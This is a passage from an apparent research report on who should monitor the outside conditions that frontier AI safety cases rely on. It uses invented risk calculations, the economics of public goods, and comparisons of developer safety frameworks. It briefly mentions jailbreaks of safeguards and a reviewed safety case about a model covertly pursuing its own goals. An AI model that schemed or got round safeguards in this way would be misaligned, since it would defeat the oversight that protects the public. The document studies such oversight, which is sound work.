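# Who should monitor the outside conditions that AI safety cases depend on

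## What is an external premise of a safety case, and what does watching one involve?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases entered formal use in the UK nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In 2024, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their plans for highly capable models. Both companies develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day.

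A safety case for an AI model relies partly on conditions outside its developer's control, such as how skilled attackers are and what people can do with rival companies' models. These conditions can change after release, so an argument that was sound at release can later fail even if the model stays the same. Developers, regulators, government institutes, independent evaluators and the writers of shared public reports could each do part of the monitoring. How to divide that work depends first on what it involves.

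### Claims, arguments and evidence

The UK Ministry of Defence's standard definition, which AISI quotes, calls for a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides such a case into four parts. The objective is the outcome the developer must show, which in the paper's example is a chance below one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective. Evidence, such as test results and expert assessments, supports the claims at the bottom. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. In the same example, the scope allows for one year of improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and the developer has to prepare a new case once real improvements exceed that allowance.

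Unlike a file of test results, a safety case includes an argument. Suppose a model fails a test of planning cyberattacks. That result supports the claim that the model gives attackers little help only if the test resembles real attacks, the testers drew out the model's full ability, and attackers have no other tool that would make up for what the model lacks. Each of these conditions is a premise, and a developer can check some far more easily than others.

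### Premises inside and outside the developer's control

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case a hypothetical developer might make for an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise expected harm above a set threshold. Some supporting premises are about the model, for instance that it behaves in testing as it will in use. Others are about the safeguards, for instance that the developer updates its filters every 24 hours against newly found jailbreaks (inputs that get round safeguards). The developer can investigate both kinds of premise by examining its own systems.

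Such an examination could not confirm some other statements in the same case, such as that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards, or that nobody in a position to corrupt the training data would plausibly want to help novices develop pathogens. These are external premises, which are statements a safety case relies on whose truth depends on the world outside the developer's control. A few premises are only partly external. For example, the case relies on the developer's red team, the people it pays to attack its safeguards, being more competent on average than the novices they stand in for. The developer chooses whom it hires but does not control how competent the novices become.

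Three external premises bear on most cases about misuse:

- **No open-weight model offers comparable help to an attacker.** Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the safeguards on a company's own servers do nothing to it. An attacker could use it in place of the guarded model, or only for the steps that the guarded model refuses.
- **Attacks still take scarce skill and money.** The novice in Clymer and colleagues' case has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and has to spend more than two weeks on an attempt before it counts as one.
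- **Rival developers keep comparable safeguards.** Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, collect the companies' own statements on this. Google DeepMind writes that its framework would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", and Anthropic describes safety as a collective action problem.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a checklist for developers, with entries on attackers' evolving capabilities and on whether the assumptions of separate safety cases are compatible. Compatibility matters between rivals because two developers can each base a safety case on the other's safeguards. If one relaxes its safeguards, the other's case loses a premise.

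### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has set a harm limit of $50 million a year and estimates the harm from one route of attack as follows. All figures are invented.

Expected yearly harm = attackers × share who get past the safeguards × chance of success × harm per success

| Situation | Attackers | Share past safeguards | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected yearly harm |
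|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 200 | 0.02 | 0.05 | $100 million | $20 million |
| More attackers | 600 | 0.02 | 0.05 | $100 million | $60 million |
| More capable attackers | 200 | 0.02 | 0.10 | $100 million | $40 million |
| Both changes | 600 | 0.02 | 0.10 | $100 million | $120 million |

At release, 4 of the 200 attackers get past the safeguards and one in twenty of those succeeds, so there is one success every five years. After both changes, 12 get past and one in ten of those succeeds, so the developer should expect more than one success a year. The model is unchanged, the safeguards still stop 98% of attackers, and repeating the release tests would give the same results.

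Watching the numbers one at a time can miss a breach of the limit. With everything else fixed, expected harm reaches the limit at 500 attackers, or at a success chance of 0.125. If attackers rose to 400 and the success chance to 0.10, alarms set at those two values would not go off, yet expected harm would be $80 million.

Published risk models have a similar structure. Anterola and colleagues multiply the yearly volume of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and splits the volume into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. It advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would raise each factor. Their answers varied much more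 for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the probabilities. Some of that difference is expected because a probability cannot exceed one. Still, no test of the AI model will supply the number of attackers or the damage.

### How the 2025 misuse case handles such quantities

Clymer and colleagues' estimate is a fuller version of the same product:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

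Here *a* is the expected number of attempts and *D* is the expected damage per success. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The developer computes the risk with and without the assistant, and the difference, called uplift, is the harm attributed to the assistant. The risk model represents safeguards as time that attackers lose. The red team measures how long it takes to get forbidden requests answered, and an attacker who loses three months to jailbreaking is assumed to have three months less to work on the attack.

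Experts on threat models supply *a*, *D*, *f*(*t*) and the chance of success without the assistant. The delay from safeguards comes from a measurement that the developer keeps repeating. Under the case's three policies, the developer tests before release, keeps testing during deployment, and corrects the deployment within one month if a test predicts that risk will cross the threshold. These tests reflect some outside conditions, because the red team searches social media and black markets for new jailbreaks as a real attacker would. As one of the safeguards, the developer also buys up black-market jailbreaks when they become cheap enough that a novice might conceivably pay for them.

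The number of attackers gets no comparable attention. One listed assumption is that the number of attempts each year is fixed. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative. That is a fair defence for as long as the margin lasts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is true enough for the decision at hand. A fixed count of attempts may be true enough in January but not in June. The case's stress test has the same limit, because it simulates a sudden collapse of all safeguards but assumes that the collapse changes neither the rate nor the spacing of attempts. Under that assumption, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which leaves time for the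 one-month response.

In their conclusion, Clymer and colleagues call for "continuously revisiting assumptions, updating threat models" and mention that the non-AI steps of an attack may become easier. None of the three policies sets a date or a signal for asking the experts again.

Revisiting a safety case will not always count against the developer. Uplift is the difference between the chance of success with the assistant and without it, so a capable new open-weight model could shrink the assistant's uplift by raising the chance of success without it, even while total harm grew. That event might strengthen a case that promises low uplift, though it would undermine one that promises low total harm, so whoever watches the premise needs to know which claim it supports.

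### Tying indicators to claims

Feakins and colleagues object that work on frontier AI safety cases concentrates on the decision to deploy, whereas in established practice engineers maintain a case from early design to decommissioning. Safety engineers have developed methods for doing this, called "dynamic safety cases". Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, trace the idea to their earlier work, which connected safety monitoring to changes in the argument. They define an indicator as a metric with a threshold and an exposure, meaning the period or number of events over which to count. For an aircraft that taxis by itself, one indicator sets a limit of one sideways departure from the runway in a million taxi operations.

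Each indicator is linked to a particular claim, assumption or protective barrier in the safety case, so a breach shows which part of the argument may have failed. Denney and Pai point out that earlier methods did not establish how much the risk had changed. Their own method feeds the measurements back into the risk assessment. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes the general purpose as correcting the "world as imagined" with the "world as observed", and notes that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires such indicators.

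The method also applies to external premises, but much of the measuring has to happen outside the AI developer. A developer can count suspicious requests to its own model, just as an airline can count its own runway departures, but attackers who use a different model leave no trace in the developer's logs.

That makes it more important to write the premises down. An assumption register is a maintained list of premises, each with an owner, an indicator and a condition that calls for reassessment. The term is not standard. The most similar established document is the Master Data and Assumptions List in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), safety guidance for UK defence projects. The guidance suggests recording assumptions that evidence cannot replace in a standalone document, which people with direct knowledge of the subject should review early. It also lists changes in the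 operating environment and major changes in technology as reasons to revise a case, but it does not pair each assumption with an indicator.

Outside reviewers have asked AI developers for something close to a register. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind extended the argument to "immediate successors" within four months, a boundary the reviewers found informal and not tied to anything measurable. They recommend explicit limits of validity and a list of events, such as new threat intelligence, that force a reassessment. They warn that even a well-built case "degrades silently" without such a mechanism. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI likewise has companies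 state the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

For the invented developer above, a register might begin like this:

| Premise | Owner | Indicator | Condition that calls for reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open-weight model offers comparable help | Head of model testing | Best open-weight score on the developer's own attack-planning tests | Score within 10% of the developer's model |
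| Attacks take scarce skill and money | Head of threat intelligence | Estimated attackers × estimated chance of success (10 at release) | Product reaches 15, or $30 million of expected harm |
| Rivals keep comparable safeguards | Head of policy | Time outside testers need to get past rivals' safeguards | Time falls by half at any major rival |

The middle row uses a product, which avoids the problem with separate alarms. Its threshold is 15 and the limit corresponds to 25, which leaves some time to respond.

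### Four tasks under one word

Keeping a register entry current involves four tasks: detecting that a premise may have changed, verifying the change, judging whether the safety case still holds, and acting on that judgment. These tasks require different information and different powers. For example, the first people to detect the rise from 200 attackers to 600 might work at a security firm that cleans up after break-ins and has never seen a safety case.

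Verifying the rise requires distinguishing an increase in attacks from better counting, which is hard with existing data. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Because so much cybercrime goes unreported, a change in victims' willingness to report it could look like a change in the amount of crime.

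Whoever judges the effect on the safety case has to know that 2% of attackers get past the safeguards and that the limit is $50 million, and a developer may well keep both figures confidential. Only the developer, or an authority with legal power over it, can respond by tightening the safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

"Responsibility for monitoring" can therefore mean any of the four tasks. Different people or organizations may do each one, and proposals for dividing them vary with the premise. An intelligence agency might detect and verify a change in attackers' skill without seeing the arguments that depend on it. The reviewers of DeepMind's case could judge but had no power to act. Their single round of review took six people about a day a week for three months, with little contact with the company. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer allows itself one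 month to respond. Rechecking one premise should be much quicker than reviewing a whole case, provided that somebody has access to the case and knows where it relies on the premise.

The British defence guidance, ASEMS, addresses part of this problem by giving the safety case a single owner, the project official with delegated responsibility for safety. A contractor may write and maintain the case, and regulators may comment on it, but the official still owns it. The project remains responsible even when it follows a regulator's advice. Under ASEMS, a project that finds evidence undermining an accepted argument should question the whole case and, if the damage to the case is serious enough, take the system out of service.

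## Why would too little monitoring be done if each party followed its own interest?

A self-interested developer has two reasons to monitor the outside conditions its safety case assumes less than the public would want. The first is that it can free ride. If someone establishes that attackers have become more capable, every developer whose safety case assumed otherwise can use the finding, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. The second is a conflict of interest, because a developer that finds that a condition no longer holds may have to restrict its own product. This conflict would remain even if developers ended free riding by sharing the cost of monitoring.

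### Knowledge as a public good

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson defined a collective consumption good as one that everybody enjoys in common, because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Richard Musgrave later proposed a different test, that nobody can keep others from using the good. Economists now usually require a public good to meet both conditions.

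Knowledge that a premise has failed meets Samuelson's condition, because one developer's use of a finding does not leave less of it for others. It meets Musgrave's condition, that no one can be excluded, only after the finder shares it. The economist Scott Barrett makes this point about disease in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Infectious Disease* (2006), where he lists surveillance as a global public good only "if reported". In his view, the 2003 SARS outbreak exposed a failure to report more than a failure to detect.

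### Five developers and a bill for $3 million

Suppose, using invented figures, that monitoring one premise costs $3 million a year and that the findings save each of five developers $2 million a year by preventing incidents. No developer will pay for the monitoring alone, because it would lose $1 million a year, even though the five together would save $10 million. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $0.6 million and be $1.4 million better off.

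The developers may still fail to agree. Any two of them could split the bill at $1.5 million each and gain $0.5 million each, but each would rather be one of the three who pay nothing. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, calls this an "intermediate" group: no member gains enough to pay for the good alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice who contributes. Such a group may obtain the good, but only with some coordination. If one developer gained $4 million instead of $2 million, the group would be "privileged", because that developer would have reason to pay the whole bill and the others could benefit without paying. The public is a "latent" group, so large that one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference. Olson expects such groups to provide nothing without compulsion or some separate reward.

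Suppose there is also a 50% chance that the finding forces each developer to restrict its model, at a cost of $5 million each. This adds an expected cost of $2.5 million, which turns each developer's gain of $1.4 million into a loss of $1.1 million.

| Arrangement | Saving | Monitoring cost | Expected cost of restriction | Net result per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer pays, no risk of restriction | $2 million | $3 million | 0 | −$1 million for the payer |
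| Five split the cost, no risk of restriction | $2 million | $0.6 million | 0 | +$1.4 million |
| Five split the cost, 50% risk of restriction | $2 million | $0.6 million | $2.5 million | −$1.1 million |
| Government pays, 50% risk of restriction | $2 million | 0 | $2.5 million | −$0.5 million |

With the cost split five ways, each developer prefers not to know once the chance of restriction exceeds 28%. When the chance of restriction is 50%, even free monitoring leaves each developer worse off. De Vries, Koopmans and colleagues argue in *The economics of improving global infectious disease surveillance* that surveillance is unlikely to reach the best level for society without public finance. Public finance would deal with the free riding here, but developers would still have reason to resist monitoring.

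The developers together lose $5.5 million under cost sharing, so society gains overall if the monitoring prevents more than that amount of harm to everyone else. But the developers have little reason to count this benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a public assessment of AI capabilities and risks, describes this as a market failure, because many potential harms from AI fall on third parties and companies may therefore invest too little in reducing them.

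### Deciding to look and deciding to report

A close formal parallel comes from epidemics. Laxminarayan and Malani (2006), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, model a country that first chooses how much to spend on surveillance and then, if it detects an outbreak, whether to tell the World Health Organization (WHO). A report brings medical help but also trade sanctions. The country reports if

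S ≤ Δp × E

where *S* is the cost of the sanctions, Δ*p* is how much the medical help reduces the chance of a full epidemic, and *E* is what an epidemic would cost the country. The sanctions can be severe. After Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned Peruvian food, and it lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity.

Sanctions that follow a report also discourage surveillance. As they grow, a country that intends to report gains less from each detection, so it spends less on surveillance. Laxminarayan and Malani also consider a subsidy that lets the WHO see all test results. A country that would rather not report then has a reason to cut its own surveillance, because the WHO can report only what has been detected.

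A developer faces the same two decisions. It might look, find that a premise has failed and keep the finding to itself, leaving other developers uninformed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists selective disclosure by companies as one reason the evidence on AI risk is biased. A law that required developers to report findings but not to look for them could lead them to look less.

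### Best effort and weakest link

Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what individuals contribute. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Only the largest contribution counts under the best-shot rule, and only the smallest under the weakest-link rule, as with a sea wall that protects only as well as its lowest stretch. The paper found that the shortfall is larger for best-shot goods than for goods that follow the sum rule, and much smaller for weakest-link goods.

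Detection and verification are mostly best-shot tasks, because one timely discovery and one sound check can serve every developer if whoever makes them shares the result. Verification fits less well, since a second, independent check does add something. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that in best-shot cases the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. That may be the wrong party, since a developer with a great deal at stake might pay for its own study of criminal groups when a security firm that already follows them could do it for less.

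Acting on a failed premise is closer to a weakest-link task. Suppose that attackers need 40 hours to get past the safeguards of each of four developers but only two hours at a fifth, whose model is just as useful to them. They will choose the fifth, even if the other four strengthen their safeguards to last 80 hours. Each developer therefore has little reason to do more than the least careful one, and all five can go on doing little. If the parties are identical, Varian finds, the best outcome they can sustain voluntarily is also the best for society. If they differ, the least motivated party sets the level of effort, and each additional party makes it more likely that one of them has very little motivation.

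Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, note that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts. Their experiments confirmed that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. If developers behave similarly, detection and verification need outside funding more than the other tasks do.

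### The problem of many hands

Neither rule is a good fit for judging whether a safety case still holds. Each case relies on a premise in its own way, so one developer's judgment cannot replace another's. The difficulty more often arises inside the company, where several people each know part of the answer. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson (1980) called this "the problem of many hands," in which it is hard to hold any official morally responsible for a decision because many officials contribute to it in different ways.

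In the earlier worked example, expected harm could exceed the limit even if neither the number of attackers nor their chance of success rose enough to set off its own alarm. If the head of threat intelligence tracks the number of attackers and the head of model testing tracks their chance of success, both can truthfully report an acceptable figure, and neither is responsible for multiplying the two.

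A developer may excuse itself from restricting its model by arguing that attackers would use a rival's instead. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects such excuses because every party could make them, which would leave nobody responsible. The developer may still be right about the attackers, in which case restricting only its own model would protect few people. Thompson also refuses to excuse deliberate or negligent ignorance, which would prevent a developer from defending itself by saying that it had not looked.

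His remedy is to name overseers in advance and hold them accountable for finding and correcting faults in how the organization works. He says they should be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these demands conflict because much of the relevant knowledge comes from experience and friendships inside the organization. Naming an owner for each entry in an assumption register applies the same idea and has the same problem. For example, the head of threat intelligence may know more about attackers than any outsider but depends on the developer for a salary.

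### False alarms and missed alarms

A developer usually pays for a false alarm itself, through lost sales and annoyed customers, while other people bear most of the cost of a missed one. It will therefore demand stronger evidence before it acts. If *F* is the cost of a needless restriction and *M* is the extra loss from failing to restrict when the premise has failed, restriction is worthwhile when the probability of failure exceeds

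F / (F + M)

Suppose that a needless restriction costs the developer $5 million, and that a missed failure costs it $20 million and the public another $75 million. If the developer counts only its own losses, it should restrict when the probability of failure exceeds 5/25, or 20%, but that threshold falls to 5/100, or 5%, when the public's losses are included.

The chance that an alarm is real will often fall between these two thresholds. For example, suppose a premise fails in 2% of months, and an indicator catches 90% of failures but also goes off in 10% of the other months. Over 1,000 months there would be 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so about 16% of alarms would be real. The developer would ignore such an alarm, although the public would want a restriction. If better verification removed half of the false alarms, the share would rise to 27%, and the developer would act without any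 change in its incentives.

Laxminarayan and Malani reach a similar conclusion about disease tests. A test that often raises false alarms discourages countries from reporting outbreaks, because a country that reports a false alarm risks sanctions in return for medical help it does not need. Public health experts have concentrated on catching every outbreak, but spending on verification to reduce false alarms can also increase the number of true warnings that lead to a response.

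### When one watcher makes others stop looking

Having another party monitor does not always increase the total amount of monitoring. In Laxminarayan and Malani's model, each dollar of outside money for surveillance generally displaces a dollar of the country's own. By the same logic, a developer that would have spent $1 million a year on tracking attackers might cut its budget to $0.6 million if a public body spent $0.4 million on the same work. Total spending would rise only if the public body spent more than $1 million.

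*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a related effect in a model with two kinds of company, one that builds a general-purpose AI system and one that adapts it for a particular use. If a regulator sets a weak safety standard for only the adapting company, the builder can invest very little in safety and rely on the adapting company to meet the standard. The final product can then be less safe than with no regulation.

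How much such a withdrawal matters depends on what each monitor can see. A public body that follows criminal forums can replace a developer's team that does the same, with little loss. But it cannot replace staff who study suspicious requests to the developer's own model unless the developer gives it access to records of those requests.

### What the five-developer model leaves out

The example omits some factors that would make monitoring more attractive, such as the cost of being caught unprepared. If failing to monitor cost each developer an additional $1.1 million a year in expected damages, lost customers or higher insurance premiums, that would cancel its loss from shared monitoring. Liability can also discourage monitoring, because a written finding may help a claimant prove that the developer knew of a danger. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*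 (2026) suggested safe harbours, which protect those who disclose risks from some legal consequences, so that risks are disclosed early enough to act on.

Reputation matters most when outsiders penalize silence as well as bad news. Laxminarayan and Malani call penalties based on mere suspicion "preemptive sanctions" and find that they encourage both surveillance and reporting, since a country that stays silent may be penalized anyway. Low-risk countries in their model also accept outside audits to dispel suspicion, which increases suspicion of the countries that refuse. In the five-developer example, shared monitoring becomes worthwhile if a developer that does not look has more than a 22% chance of facing the same $5 million restriction on suspicion alone.

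Sincere concern for safety would also change the result. If monitoring spared the public $20 million of harm, a developer that gave this harm even 6% of the weight it gives its own profits would favour sharing the cost. But well-meaning developers would still need to coordinate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which the chance that at least one party makes a harmful mistake rises with the number of well-meaning parties acting separately on imperfect knowledge. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a premise still held, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41%.

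The example also assumes that a finding can only hurt a developer commercially. But some changes strengthen a claim of low uplift, as in the case of a new open-weight model, and a developer has good reason to look for those.

Finally, developers interact repeatedly and can respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it, but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk either can be an equilibrium, and at high risk only restraint can. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities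 until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A rival's unreleased capabilities are themselves an external premise, and the rival has a commercial reason to conceal them.

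## What do AI developers undertake to watch, and who inside the company does it?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for handling severe risks from their models. All three mention conditions outside their control, mainly rivals' models and attackers' methods. But most of the events that require them to reassess a model are changes to the model itself, so a purely external change can go months without a formal response.

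Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which is voluntary, reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated 17 April, which was still the newest version listed in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* in July.

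On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed a broader approach than its Preparedness Framework and would revise the framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it still used the 2025 thresholds to classify its new model, Astra.

### Which outside conditions the frameworks name

Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its rivals. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment to delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an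 argument, Anthropic will at least match their overall reduction of risk. It also promises to make a significant effort to catch up when a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost.

Keeping these promises requires knowing what rivals can do and how well they protect their models. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. The policy does not assign anyone in particular to collect it.

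Before a deployment, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews other companies' models that have crossed OpenAI's capability thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI also follows new techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and treats any single test result as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. The Frontier Governance Framework adds market analyses, outside research and threat intelligence to the evidence OpenAI may use.

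Google DeepMind considers outside conditions when a model reaches a "critical capability level", the point at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. To decide whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, the company considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models, and the frequency and severity of past related incidents. This incident history is close to the information needed for two figures in the earlier worked example, the number of attackers and the harm per successful attack.

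These clauses all list what the company should consider, but none gives a number for an outside condition, as an entry in an assumption register would.

### What sets off a reassessment

| Company | Changes to its own models | Outside news | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public release of a significantly more capable model; internal use of a model with significantly greater risks | No trigger for a new risk analysis | Risk Report every three to six months |
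| OpenAI | New frontier model; major new agent; significant change in how people can use a model | Evidence that safeguards are failing; significant new information about a type of risk; sudden severe risk | Framework review at least once a year; check on model reports every six months |
| Google DeepMind | First external release; later version with materially greater capabilities | Progress fast enough to make the safety buffer inadequate | "Periodic" framework review |

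A Risk Report is Anthropic's published assessment of the catastrophic risks of its models and whether their benefits justify those risks. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this date in version 3.4 so that staff preparing a report would not have to add very recent developments at short notice. A report may include later information, but Anthropic does not promise to include all of it.

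Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 July with a coverage date of 1 June, and publishes the next one on 1 January. On 2 June another company releases an open-weight model that gives attackers comparable help. Anthropic can leave that model out of the July report, so it doesn't have to account for it until the January report, nearly seven months after the release.

Anthropic has two triggers for publishing an analysis between reports, but neither would shorten the wait for one when outside conditions change. The first applies when Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed in public. Under the second, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either through misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developer did not intend)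 or by automating research. Another company's release of an open-weight model would not meet either condition, nor would a fall in the skill that an attack requires.

In the earlier worked example, expected harm reached $120 million a year. At that rate, seven months would bring $70 million in expected harm, more than the developer's limit for a whole year. Anthropic could respond sooner, since its policy allows it to pause development or deployment at any time, but its staff would be acting on their own initiative and without a deadline.

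Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round three days late, and that it lengthened the interval to six months partly to avoid rushed work, having found that the shorter cycle led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The risk of rushed work is a good reason not to write a full Risk Report every month. It is a weaker reason not to check a single premise monthly, since that might only involve running an existing set of tests on the newest open-weight models.

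OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has more ways for outside news to start a review. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the information and then review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. These steps match the tasks of verifying and judging, and the evidence could come from outside the company. Staff can also use a "fast track" to ask the Safety Advisory Group to consider a rapidly developing risk urgently. However, the fast track is optional, and none of these clauses sets a deadline.

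Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed.

Google DeepMind assesses a model before its first external release. It requires another full assessment for a later version if the model has materially greater capabilities and the company believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A change in the outside world would therefore not require a new assessment by itself. The company may test more often or adjust its warning thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer has become too small. It will review the whole framework "periodically" but does not state an interval.

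Anthropic therefore has the firmest timetable for publishing an assessment, and OpenAI has the widest set of reasons to begin one early. A framework that combined the two would let outside news trigger a review and would set a deadline for finishing it.

### Who drafts, who approves and who can object

At Anthropic, staff specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The officer, an employee, is responsible for carrying out the policy, interpreting it where it is unclear, approving decisions about developing and deploying models, and handling reports of violations.

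The chief executive and the officer then send the report, their decisions and the internal criticism to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps choose the company's directors. The Board and the Trust usually receive the report after it is approved. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when the argument relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to require an outside review.

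Employees can object by giving feedback on the draft report, and at least 200 of them receive the unredacted version. Their feedback goes to the people who approve the report, then to the Board and the Trust. Staff can also raise possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, with the Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive who does not report to that officer. The Board receives a quarterly summary of these concerns.

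Outside conditions can change without anyone breaching the policy. Suppose an analyst concludes in August, a month after a Risk Report, that the number of attackers has tripled. The analyst has no breach to report. They can tell a manager, but they may have no formal opportunity to challenge the risk assessment until the next report is drafted.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the company's threat models, which describe how someone could cause severe harm with a model. This makes it the group that comes closest to being responsible for many of OpenAI's assumptions about outside conditions. It also reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy the model. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision.

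The group cannot block that decision, and OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group's participation. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. A committee of the Board can demand information and review decisions, and the Board can reverse them. Any employee may raise concerns about violations of the framework or how the company applies it.

The Frontier Governance Framework also has the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for EU purposes and the company's lawyers oversee changes to the framework. OpenAI assesses the framework at least every 12 months, taking account of factors its lawyers consider, such as advances in frontier models and incidents elsewhere in the industry. This is one of the clearest commitments to look at outside events in any of the documents. But the assessment covers whether the framework is adequate,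 not whether the safety case for a particular model still holds.

People in formal roles also depend on staff to gather evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. If the report was right, the Safety Advisory Group could have kept all its formal duties while losing some of the people who supplied it with evidence.

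Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly only after a designated internal body approves a documented safety case, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version, welcomes some of the changes but calls the new governance section "thin". Its main criticism is that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

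In all three companies, insiders normally judge whether a model is safe enough and also control the response. This saves time because nobody has to explain a confidential safety case to an outsider before acting, but it raises the conflict Thompson described between knowledge and independence. OpenAI's advisers are close to the evidence but owe their positions to the leadership they advise. Anthropic's Trust is more independent but usually sees the finished report.

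### Comparison points fixed in the past

To measure how much its model helps an attacker, a developer has to decide what the attacker would otherwise use. It can compare the model with the best alternative available today, or choose a past year and keep comparing with what was available then.

OpenAI does the second for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then requires safeguards before it releases the model. ChatGPT had not been released in 2021, so the baseline is a novice with search engines and textbooks but no capable chatbot.

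Comparing models with the tools of a fixed year keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice using the tools of 2021 has a 1% chance of making a weapon, and that a developer requires stronger safeguards when its model raises the chance by at least three percentage points. Each new model is compared below with both the 2021 tools and the previous model.

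| Model | Novice's chance of success | Gain over 2021 tools | Gain over previous best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
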